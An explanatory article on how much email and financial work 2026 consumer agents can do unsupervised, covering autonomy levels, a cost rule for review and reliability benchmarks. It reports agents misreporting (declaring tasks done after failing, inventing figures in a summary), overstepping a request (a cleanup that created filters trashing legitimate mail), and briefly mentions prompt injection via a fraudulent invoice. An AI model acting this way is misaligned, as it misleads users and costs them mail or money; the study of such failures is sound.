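# How far language-model agents can work unsupervised on email and financial tasks

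## What does it mean to hand email or money to an agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over several steps. It does this by calling software tools, such as a mail program, calendar, web browser or payment service. A chatbot can explain an unpaid bill and suggest a reply, but the user still has to send the reply and pay. An agent with access to the user's mailbox and bank account can also send the reply and pay the bill. Its messages and payments usually look like the user's own to the people and firms that receive them.

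An agent works unsupervised when no person checks each action before it takes effect. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the agent gets the task right, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and what the surrounding software allows the agent to do. The same agent may be safe to leave alone with a calendar but not with a savings account.

### The consumer agents of 2026

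Four products made the question practical for ordinary users in 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the earliest, a free program, in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and passes them to a language model from an outside company. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars, which people give to projects that interest them, are the nearest thing to a user count, but many of the people who gave one may never have run the program.

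On 8 September 2026 Meta announced Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". It can order groceries online or call customer service for the user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put daily use at about 25% of the people who had set Muse up, which would be about 2.5 million. Zuckerberg named shopping and connecting the agent to email and calendars among the popular uses.

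OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, followed on 29 September (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). At first only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, could use them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the agents need a lot of computing power and that a small release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the lower-priced ChatGPT Plus worldwide. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*) treats this as a move against Meta.

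On the day Dots appeared, the American stockbroker Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, which trade for the customer from inside its app. Robinhood (2026) said eligible US customers would get the agents "soon", but Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. The available user figure is for an earlier tool, which had let customers connect their own agents since May. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for that purpose.

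Many smaller firms sell something similar. Caplan was testing twelve agents in October and thought the early ones helped most with email (*How I'm Using AI Agents*, 2026).

### How an agent carries out a request

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox itself, so a second program, which engineers often call a harness, acts on that text in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's goal, any standing instructions, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the words for a mail search. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of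 another call, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Users can often change the model and keep the harness. Roberts describes a demonstration of Robinhood Agents in which the user picked one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The model affects how good the agent's judgement is, while the harness and the services it connects to determine what the agent can access.

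Suppose a user writes "deal with the plumber's invoice". The model first searches the mailbox for the plumber's name and finds three messages: a quote for $430, an invoice for $480 and a reminder. It opens the invoice, which gives a due date of Friday and an account number. The invoice is $50 higher than the quote, so the model searches again and opens an exchange about a replacement valve, in which the plumber asked for $50 more and the user answered "fine". This explains the difference, so the model uses the mail tool to draft a reply saying that payment will arrive on Friday, and the bank's tool to schedule $480 for that day. After these six tool calls, it writes a short report to the user and the loop stops.

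Even this small job can go wrong in several ways. The model sees only the parts of the mailbox that its searches return. If the second search had missed the exchange about the valve, the model would have had no explanation for the extra $50. It would have had to choose between paying, querying the amount with the plumber and asking the user, because "deal with" could mean any of the three. If the model misreads the account number at the second call, the wrong number also reappears in the payment order and the report, where it looks no different from a correct one. On longer jobs, the record can outgrow the amount of text that the model can read. The harness then replaces the older part with a summary (context compaction), which may leave out something the user asked for at the start.

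The harness can start the loop without a person, either at a fixed hour or whenever a message arrives. Caplan counts this among the main differences between an agent and a chatbot, and gives the example of an agent that noticed an appointment in a buried email and warned that it was missing from the calendar. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal, all after the user has closed the app. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from the weeks after launch, reports that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, so roughly a million people were using it in a week when they hadn't prompted it.

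Agents that run on their own make many tool calls. In late September, Robinhood counted almost 30 million uses of its tools by agents each day, an average of about 200 for each of 150,000 accounts. Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" at that rate, but a tool call may only check a share price, and most of these presumably did. Nobody is going to check 200 calls a day by hand, so the practical question is which ones a person should see first.

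### Degrees of autonomy

The plumber's invoice can go through an agent's hands in five ways, from the least freedom to the most:

1. Read and report. The agent finds the invoice, compares it with the quote and tells the user that $480 falls due on Friday. The user writes the reply and makes the payment.
2. Draft. The agent also writes the reply and prepares the payment details, and the user sends both.
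3. Act after approval. The agent proposes the reply and the payment, then waits at an approval step. Once the user accepts, the agent sends the one and orders the other.
4. Act alone within limits. The user has allowed payments of up to $500 to firms that the user has paid before. The agent pays the $480 and reports afterwards. An invoice for $700, or one from a new plumber, goes back to the user.
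5. Act alone without limits. The agent can send any message and pay any sum to anyone, and the user may first learn of a payment from the bank statement.

Drafting and acting after approval look almost alike, since the user presses a button either way, but they require different powers. A drafting agent doesn't need to be able to send email or make payments, whereas an agent that acts after approval has that ability and is restrained only by the approval step. Here, work counts as unsupervised once the agent acts alone within limits. An agent that only reads also runs its searches unchecked, but they don't change the mailbox or the bank balance.

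One agent can work at several of these degrees of autonomy within a single job. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the sale and checks the shop's price-match policy on its own, then starts a refund request once the user approves. The degree of autonomy therefore depends more on the action than on the product. It can also depend on a setting. Robinhood's agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns approvals off.

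How much an approval protects users depends on what they can see when they give it. A prompt that reads "Pay $480 to the plumber?" lets them catch a wrong amount but not a wrong account number, because it doesn't show the number.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

If an agent reports only after it acts, the report is most useful when the user can still undo the action. In email, labelling, archiving and drafting are reversible. Deleting usually is too, because many mail services keep deleted messages for some weeks. Sending is irreversible. Once a plumber has read a promise to pay on Friday, a correction can't remove it, and no later message can take back a disclosure, such as the highest price the user would have accepted.

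Financial actions are harder to sort by whether they can be undone. If an agent schedules a payment to a plumber for Friday, the user can normally cancel it until the bank begins to process it. After the transfer settles, the user may have to ask the plumber to return the money or dispute the payment with the bank. If the agent buys shares, the user can sell them a minute later, but only at the current price, and any loss remains. A mistaken train booking may be refundable for a fee after an hour on the phone. The fee and the hour are the mistake's error cost, which is the loss it causes plus the work of correcting it.

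Even a reversible action can be undone only if the user notices the mistake in time. If the agent schedules a payment on Monday and the user doesn't read its report until Sunday, the user will have missed the chance to cancel. The report is also weak evidence, because it comes from the same model that did the work and repeats anything that model misread. For an independent check, the user has to look at the invoice or the bank's record.

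Holding every action for approval can also harm the user. If the user is on holiday and doesn't answer, the agent may miss a due date and incur a late fee. For a $480 bill from a known plumber, the delay may well do more harm than the small chance of a wrong payment. But the risk of a mistake outweighs the harm of waiting when the agent would be transferring the user's savings to a new account.

### Instructions and permissions

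A user who wants to approve every payment can tell the agent "ask me first". The harness adds that instruction to the text the model reads, and the model will usually follow it, but the payment tool still works if the model ignores it. The alternative is a permission, which the surrounding software grants or withholds. The user can set the harness or the bank account to hold every payment order until the user presses a button. Then no money moves without the user's approval, even if the model overlooks the instruction among the other text, loses it in context compaction, or mistakes a line in a fraudulent invoice for a command from its user, an attack called prompt injection.

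One of the orders Roberts quotes, "Buy $200 of Ford stock", contains an instruction of this kind. If the model turned the $200 into an order for $2,000, the instruction would not stop the trade. A cap on trade size would, if the software enforced it, and Robinhood's customers can set one. Without a cap, the agent could spend at most the balance of the separate account that Robinhood requires for it, because it has no access to the customer's other money at Robinhood.

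Permissions for email and shopping tend to be coarser. An agent that can send mail can often send any message to any address. Ortiz reports that Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords. Unless other software restricts it, a logged-in agent can generally do anything the user can do on the site, including changing the delivery address or closing the account. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the task needs. For the invoice, those would be permissions to read the plumber's messages, draft a reply and pay one firm up to a set sum.

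This rule is hard to apply to personal agents because much of their value comes from wide access. Caplan found that Dots and another agent, Thine, became much more useful once they had access to email, calendar, documents and meeting transcripts. An agent that could read only the plumber's messages would not have spotted the forgotten appointment.

Permissions also cannot express every condition a user cares about. Software can easily check an amount, payee or date against a limit, because the payment order contains all three. It is harder for software to establish whether the plumber fitted the valve, or whether the user's "fine" referred to the extra $50. A user who does not want to check such things personally has to rely on the model's reading of the mailbox, and a payment limit will not stop a mistaken $480 payment if the amount is within the limit.

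## How reliable must an agent be before its work can go unchecked?

Each review of an agent's action costs a little, but it saves money only when the agent has made a mistake and the reviewer catches it. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the action contains a harmful error, the cost L of that error, the share d of errors that a reviewer catches in time, and the cost c of one review. The review cost c is mostly the reviewer's time, plus any harm from the delay.

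### The break-even rule

Without a review, the user loses p × L on average. With one, the user pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Skipping the review is cheaper when

p × L < c + p × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

p × d × L < c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose an agent sorts incoming mail into folders and puts 2% of messages in the wrong one. A misfiled message costs the user $1 on average, mostly in time spent looking for it. A reviewer would catch 90% of the mistakes, spending ten seconds on each message, which is worth about 8 cents. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $1, or 1.8 cents. Because the review costs more than four times as much as it saves, the user should let the agent file mail unchecked.

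Now suppose the same agent makes bank transfers and gets only one in 1,000 wrong, but a wrong transfer costs $5,000. The reviewer again catches 90% of mistakes and spends a minute, worth 50 cents, on each review. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × $5,000, or $4.50, nine times its cost. So the transfers need checking and the messages don't, even though the agent is 20 times less likely to make a mistake with a transfer.

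Under this rule, a review is worth its cost only if the error rate p is above c / (d × L). That threshold is 8.9% for filing and about 1 in 9,000 for transfers, so how reliable an agent must be to work unsupervised depends on the task.

The value of review depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent. If an agent's errors lose an average of $5 per transfer and each review costs 50 cents, users who approve transfers out of habit and catch only 10% of the wrong ones gain nothing by reviewing, because each review prevents an average of 50 cents of loss. That doesn't make the agent any safer to leave unchecked. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong transfers reduces the total cost to $1 per transfer, with 50 cents for the review and 50 cents for the errors that slip through. Comparing the cost with and without review shows whether to review, but users also have to ask whether the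 agent's work is worth the lower of those costs.

### Losses too large to average

Averages treat a thousand losses of $1 and a single loss of $1,000 as equal. Suppose each transfer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of emptying a $50,000 account, for an average loss of 50 cents. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors prevents an average loss of 45 cents per transfer but costs 50 cents, so by the rule the user should skip the review. A bank that handled a million of these transfers would expect about ten such losses and could budget for them. A person who makes 20 transfers a month for ten years has a 2.4% chance of losing everything in the account, and can't spread the loss across many accounts as the bank can.

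Estimates of p are also least reliable when losses are rare. After n trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent gets fewer than 1 in 9,000 transfers wrong would take about 27,000 transfers without a mistake, and 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. A trial of a few hundred tasks may include no catastrophic failures, and its average loss will then be lower than the agent's true average.

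A cap on losses works even if nobody knows how likely an error is. If the software lets the agent move no more than $500 a month, its errors can lose at most $500 a month. The cap has to cover the total as well as each payment, because an agent can repeat a mistake. Financial work that nobody checks therefore needs both a low average loss and a worst case that the user can afford. Email is harder to protect this way, since no setting puts a dollar limit on the harm from disclosing private information.

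### How errors accumulate

An agent rarely finishes a job in one step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all steps in a 20-step job succeed is 0.99^20, or 82%. At 95% per step, the agent would finish only 36% of these jobs correctly. To finish 99% of them correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that searches for a misspelled name gets no results and can try again, so some errors do no lasting damage. Other errors spread, as when a misread account number reappears in the payment order and the report. A calculation that assumes independent steps therefore gives a first estimate of reliability, and results on complete jobs are better evidence than results on single steps.

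Errors accumulate over the steps of a job, which affects where a review should go. The job with the plumber's invoice took six tool calls. If each succeeded 99% of the time, all six would succeed 94% of the time. A person who checks the payment just before the agent orders it can catch mistakes from every earlier step in one review. The p in the rule is then the chance of a harmful error anywhere in the job so far, which could be as high as 6% here.

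### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly on all k attempts. It is easy to confuse with the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit emailing customers, who would receive every attempt.

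To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, s. The chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all successes is

C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The testers average this over all tasks. If an agent succeeds on six of eight runs of a task, its pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or 54%, while its pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

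Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 90%. The first has an independent 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The second always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%.

These agents need different supervision. With the first, every task carries the same risk, so none is safe enough to exempt from review. However, the user can have the agent prepare the payment details twice and check them only when the two versions disagree, since both would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Repeating the work doesn't help with the second agent, because the same task fails every time. Once the user knows which task that is, a person can take it over and leave the other nine to the agent.

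Actual agents fall somewhere between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight. The second figure would have been 2% if failures were independent and 61% if the agent always failed the same tasks. The agent therefore solved some tasks every time, some only sometimes and some never. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups.

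A company that handles the same refund request every day can do this sorting in advance. It's harder for someone with a personal agent, because the agent's tasks rarely repeat exactly.

### The Princeton reliability tracker

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success, which they call accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and put the results online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

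The study used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In the airline part of τ-bench, another language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent must follow the airline's written rules, and a run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning.

Rabanser and colleagues scored each agent from 0 to 1 on four dimensions.

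Consistency is how similarly the agent behaves when it repeats a task. The researchers ran every task five times. Each task's outcome score was (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. The full consistency score also covers how much the agent's sequence of actions and its use of time and computing varied between runs.

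Robustness is how well an agent's accuracy holds up when conditions change. The researchers reworded each request in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its usual accuracy, capped at 1.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence, as a fraction, and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task it got right and 0.19 on one it got wrong.

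Safety covers the harm an agent does by breaking rules. GPT-4o, a language model, checked the record of each run for breaches, such as a wrong refund or a cancellation the customer had not asked for. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a breach and the average severity of a breach.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. They treat it as a separate requirement, much as a cap on L is separate from a low average loss.

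Princeton publishes detailed scores model by model, including those in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and a *Provider* page for Google. On the airline tasks, they were:

| Model and release | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
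| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The main finding is that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over these two years, though the size of the gap depends on the benchmark and on how the two scales are compared. Accuracy started low and had more room to rise, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score each measure covered. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench's airline tasks covered about half of that distance and reliability about 40%. The gap was larger on GAIA, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2% between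 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, half of the remaining distance, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82, less than a fifth. Princeton also found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's model of April 2026, no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules make steady behaviour easier. A personal agent that works across the web and a private mailbox probably faces conditions closer to GAIA's.

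The agents handled broken tools well. They were less consistent when the researchers reworded a request, and the models differed widely in how much this affected them. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do the same job.

A model can score high on safety and still commit frequent breaches. GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 combines breaches on about 6% of tasks with an average severity of 0.6, where 1 is the worst. Across all the models, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

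### Can the agent say when it needs checking?

If an agent's errors were predictable, the user could review far fewer messages. Suppose the filing agent, with its 2% error rate, marked a tenth of all messages as doubtful, and half of its errors were among them. The error rate among the doubtful messages would be 10%, so reviewing one would cost 8 cents and prevent an average loss of 9 cents. The error rate among the rest would be about 1%, too low to justify reviewing them.

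Present agents are poor at telling which of the airline tasks they completed and which they failed. The tracker measures discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.57 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.52. When Rabanser and colleagues set aside the tasks on which an agent was least confident, most models did no better on the rest than if the tasks had been set aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

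Newer models score higher on predictability partly because they are more accurate. An agent that always stated the same confidence, equal to its average success rate, would score 0.84 at GPT-5.5's accuracy, the same as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, below the 0.76 it would have scored by this method. GPT-5.5 is mostly no longer overconfident on average, which helps someone decide whether to use it at all, but its stated confidence gives only a modest hint about which tasks to check. For now, it is safer to choose what to review by the possible loss than by the agent's stated confidence.

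Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. Under the break-even rule, whether it can work alone depends on the cost of an error. If every failure is harmful, a 10% failure rate is slightly too high even for the invented filing job, where the limit was 8.9%. If a misfiled message cost 50 cents instead of $1, the same agent could file unsupervised.

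### How far to trust the tracker

The newest models in the tracker date from spring 2026, and their makers have since released successors. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model with only one harness per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and used settings that reduce random variation, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They also left out deliberate attacks.

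Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contained errors. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the airline's rules forbid, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed. An agent that did the right thing on such a task received a failing mark. Princeton's results therefore use only the 26 sound tasks, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8%, compared with 52.8% on the full set. Later versions of τ-bench contain corrections, which *SEATauBench* (2026) adopted for its tests in Southeast Asian languages.

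Princeton found the opposite problem in GAIA, where agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored beside the question or on public websites. It blocked access to both. It also found that its own harness was missing a piece of software, which had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Before the repair, those failures would have looked like a weakness of the models.

Twenty-six tasks is also a very small sample. The choice of tasks alone could move an accuracy of 80% by about 8 points either way, so the table cannot rank the three newest models. Even a perfect result on all 130 runs would show only that the error rate was below about 2.3%, and that assumes five runs of one task are as informative as runs of five different tasks. That bound would be low enough for filing messages in the invented case, but it is hundreds of times too high for the transfers.

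### Consistency on easy questions

Newer models still can't always repeat a success, even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. Some were plain text, such as reordering the letters of a word, while others involved counting objects or reading a sign in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

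The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. One wrong answer out of the 16 fails the family, so lower scores are expected. The five models averaged 86% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93.4% on single answers to 73.7%.

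Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, much like the agent that always fails the same task. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right, much like the agent with bad luck.

The failures were also hard to predict from answers to similar questions. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Seeing an agent read three invoices correctly is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it will read a fourth correctly.

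Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday requests. The models also had no tools and did not have to complete jobs. A single person working without aids also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The study did not measure how consistent people are over 16 answers.

But people and models tend to fail on different questions. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or mistaking a direction, while people did best on the visual questions. This makes d in the break-even rule higher for a human reviewer. Someone who glances at a photographed invoice may well catch a digit that the model misread. A second model seems less likely to catch it, because different companies' models often failed the same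 question in the study. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

### Errors that models share

Toloka, a company that builds test environments for AI laboratories, has found the same pattern in office work. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) covers about 1,000 private tasks in fields such as logistics, airline operations and staff services at a bank. Toloka ran 18 models, aiming for five attempts at each task, and compared the final database field by field with an expert's answer. The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 52% of the tasks on all five attempts. Toloka produced these figures itself and benefits commercially if customers believe public benchmarks overstate reliability.

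The results on repeated errors are the most relevant to supervision. De la Gueronniere looked at tasks that an OpenAI or Anthropic model sometimes passed but failed at least twice. In 74% of those cases, every failed attempt had the same wrong value in the same field. In one example, GPT-5.5 handled a complaint from a guest who had booked three bedrooms and found two. It issued the same $313 refund on all five attempts, but recorded it correctly as a full refund three times and incorrectly as a partial refund twice.

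Models from different companies also made matching mistakes. When two leading models from rival laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one wrong value 74% of the time. When de la Gueronniere compared their errors on two unrelated tasks from the same field of work, the figure was 32%.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. Toloka identified 187 suspect tasks on which at least 12 models gave the same answer and the expert gave another. Leaving those tasks out raises the best model's score by 13.5 points. De la Gueronniere argues that the findings about repeated and shared errors hold regardless of which tasks count towards the score. That is too confident, because if the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all appear to make the same mistake repeatedly. This is a serious possibility, since nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks turned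 out to be faulty. The 74% is best read as an upper estimate, though Kelly and colleagues, who checked their questions in several rounds, also found models failing together.

Even a weaker version of the finding undermines two substitutes for a human reviewer. Running the agent twice and comparing the results catches only the errors that vary between runs. Having another company's model check the work catches only the errors that the two models don't share, so the checker's d is lower than one would expect from its own test scores. The agent's closing report can't replace a reviewer either. In Toloka's trials, nearly all the models reported the job as done about as often after a failure as after a success.

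Ordinary software can supply some of the missing independence because it does not rely on a model's reading of the task. A program can compare the account number in a payment order with the one the user paid last time, and it will catch a misread digit even if every model agrees on it. Such checks help less with questions of judgement, where Toloka's agents did worst. On the tasks they failed, the agents correctly filled in about 93% of the mechanical fields, such as amounts and reference numbers, but only 77% of the fields that required applying a policy, such as whether a case was urgent enough to pass to a person.

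## Which email and calendar tasks can agents complete?

Researchers test email agents mostly on mock mailboxes, because messages sent from a real one can't be taken back. WorkBench, a 2024 benchmark, set 690 tasks in five simulated workplace databases. Li, Choe and colleagues point out in *CLAWSBENCH* (2026) that WorkBench left out features that complicate real office software, such as message threads and files that inherit a folder's permissions. Agent-Diff, a later benchmark, has 224 tasks for a calendar and the office messaging service Slack, but it does not score unsafe actions separately. Three benchmarks from spring 2026 come closer to the work people now give agents.

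### How the tests work

ClawsBench tests agents on 44 tasks in working copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Li and colleagues built the copies and checked their responses against recordings from real accounts. Thirty of the tasks use a single service and 14 use several. A program scores each run by comparing the databases before and after it, so an agent gets no credit for merely reporting that it sent an email.

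Twenty of the tasks are ordinary jobs, such as updating a calendar after a cancellation. The other 24 give the agent a chance to do harm, for instance by placing a confidential file in a folder that the user wants to share. Scores on these 24 tasks run from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that does something harmful and irreversible scores below 0. The success rate is the share of ordinary-task runs that score at least 0.8. For the other 24 tasks, the unsafe action rate is the share of runs that score below 0, and the safe completion rate is the share that score at least 0.8.

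The researchers also varied the agent's setup, running six models in four harnesses, with or without two additions to the text the model reads. One addition explains the commands for each service. The other lists ten rules. Five are about safety, such as looking for protected messages before deleting anything, and five are about doing the job properly, such as working through every item on a list. The researchers tested 33 combinations and ran each task five times.

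The additions mattered far more than the choice of model. In OpenClaw, the six models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks with neither addition and 39–63% with both. Without them, many runs ended within three steps because the agent hadn't discovered that it could reach the mailbox. The best result in any harness was 64%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after studying an agent's failures on 40 of the same 44 tasks, so these agents would probably do worse on unfamiliar work.

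The second benchmark, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. The benchmark simulates small companies with 47 applications between them, including inboxes, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. The agent receives one request, can't ask questions, and has to find the right commands by keyword search. It passes only if every check on the final data succeeds, including checks that it did not take certain actions, such as emailing the wrong team. There are 600 public tasks and more than 600 private ones, which Zapier uses for its official scores.

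*Claw-Anything* (2026) focuses on private life. Each of its 200 tasks gives the agent access to the accounts of a fictional person with more than three months of recorded activity. A task involves about ten services on average and about 190,000 words of background, compared with 12,000 or fewer in six similar benchmarks. A language model wrote these people's histories, which deliberately include irrelevant events and contradictions.

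### Finding and summarising mail

A user who trusts a wrong summary may act on it. The crudest error in a summary is made-up data. In one ClawsBench run, Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to summarise financial reports from a mailbox. It gave a bank balance of about $278,000 when the true balance was about $3.2 million, and it made up the other figures too. The more capable models tended to misinterpret data instead of inventing it.

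Even good models can fail to find the right message. Shepard and Salimans found that agents often gave up when a general search returned nothing, or looked only where they expected the information to be, such as in a customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. In *Claw-Anything*, scores fell as the fictional user's history grew longer and as the share of irrelevant events rose. But removing the history reduced success on the tasks that depended on it from 21% to zero.

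The headline scores don't separate summaries from other work, and AutomationBench doesn't grade the agent's written reply. The scores therefore don't show how often an agent's morning digest leaves out an urgent message. Users can't easily find out either, since a digest doesn't list what it omitted.

### Sorting mail

Agents sorting mail often stop too early. Given a list of 12 emails, the agents that Shepard and Salimans tested frequently handled some correctly and then reported the whole list as done. The ClawsBench rules call incomplete lists "the single most common failure mode".

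An agent can also do more than the user wanted. When asked for a one-time inbox cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 filters that would send future mail from legitimate senders, including the payments company Stripe, to the trash. Filters keep running after the task ends, and the user may not notice that messages are missing until it is too late to recover them.

None of these results include the share of individual messages that an agent misfiles, which is needed to apply the break-even rule. An agent that files 11 of 12 messages correctly fails a strictly scored task, but its error rate per message is 8.3%, just below the 8.9% at which checking became worthwhile in the invented filing job.

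### Drafting replies

There is less evidence on drafting than its popularity would suggest. Shepard and Salimans excluded from AutomationBench any test that would require someone to judge the quality of prose, so it checks only whether a message contains the right facts and reaches the right address. Agents often failed even these checks because they paraphrased or left out details that the request told them to include. A user who reads the draft before sending it can fix these errors in seconds.

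Researchers would need a trial with real correspondents to learn whether people would send an agent's drafts unchanged and whether correcting them is faster than writing from scratch. A mock mailbox cannot show whether a reply strikes the right tone with a difficult customer or an old friend.

### Scheduling

An agent can move a meeting with one command, so most of the difficulty is in deciding which meeting to move. In one AutomationBench task, a video call and a calendar event overlap at 2 pm. The agent must look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, check the inbox for emails that override it, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and tell colleagues what it did.

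Agents failed a ClawsBench staff rota task in all 33 combinations. The agent had to read the rota in a document, check the calendar for leave, follow a Slack discussion in which colleagues swapped shifts, and post a corrected version. Information in any of these sources can override the others, so an agent that reads the calendar but misses the last message about a swap will produce a plausible but incorrect rota.

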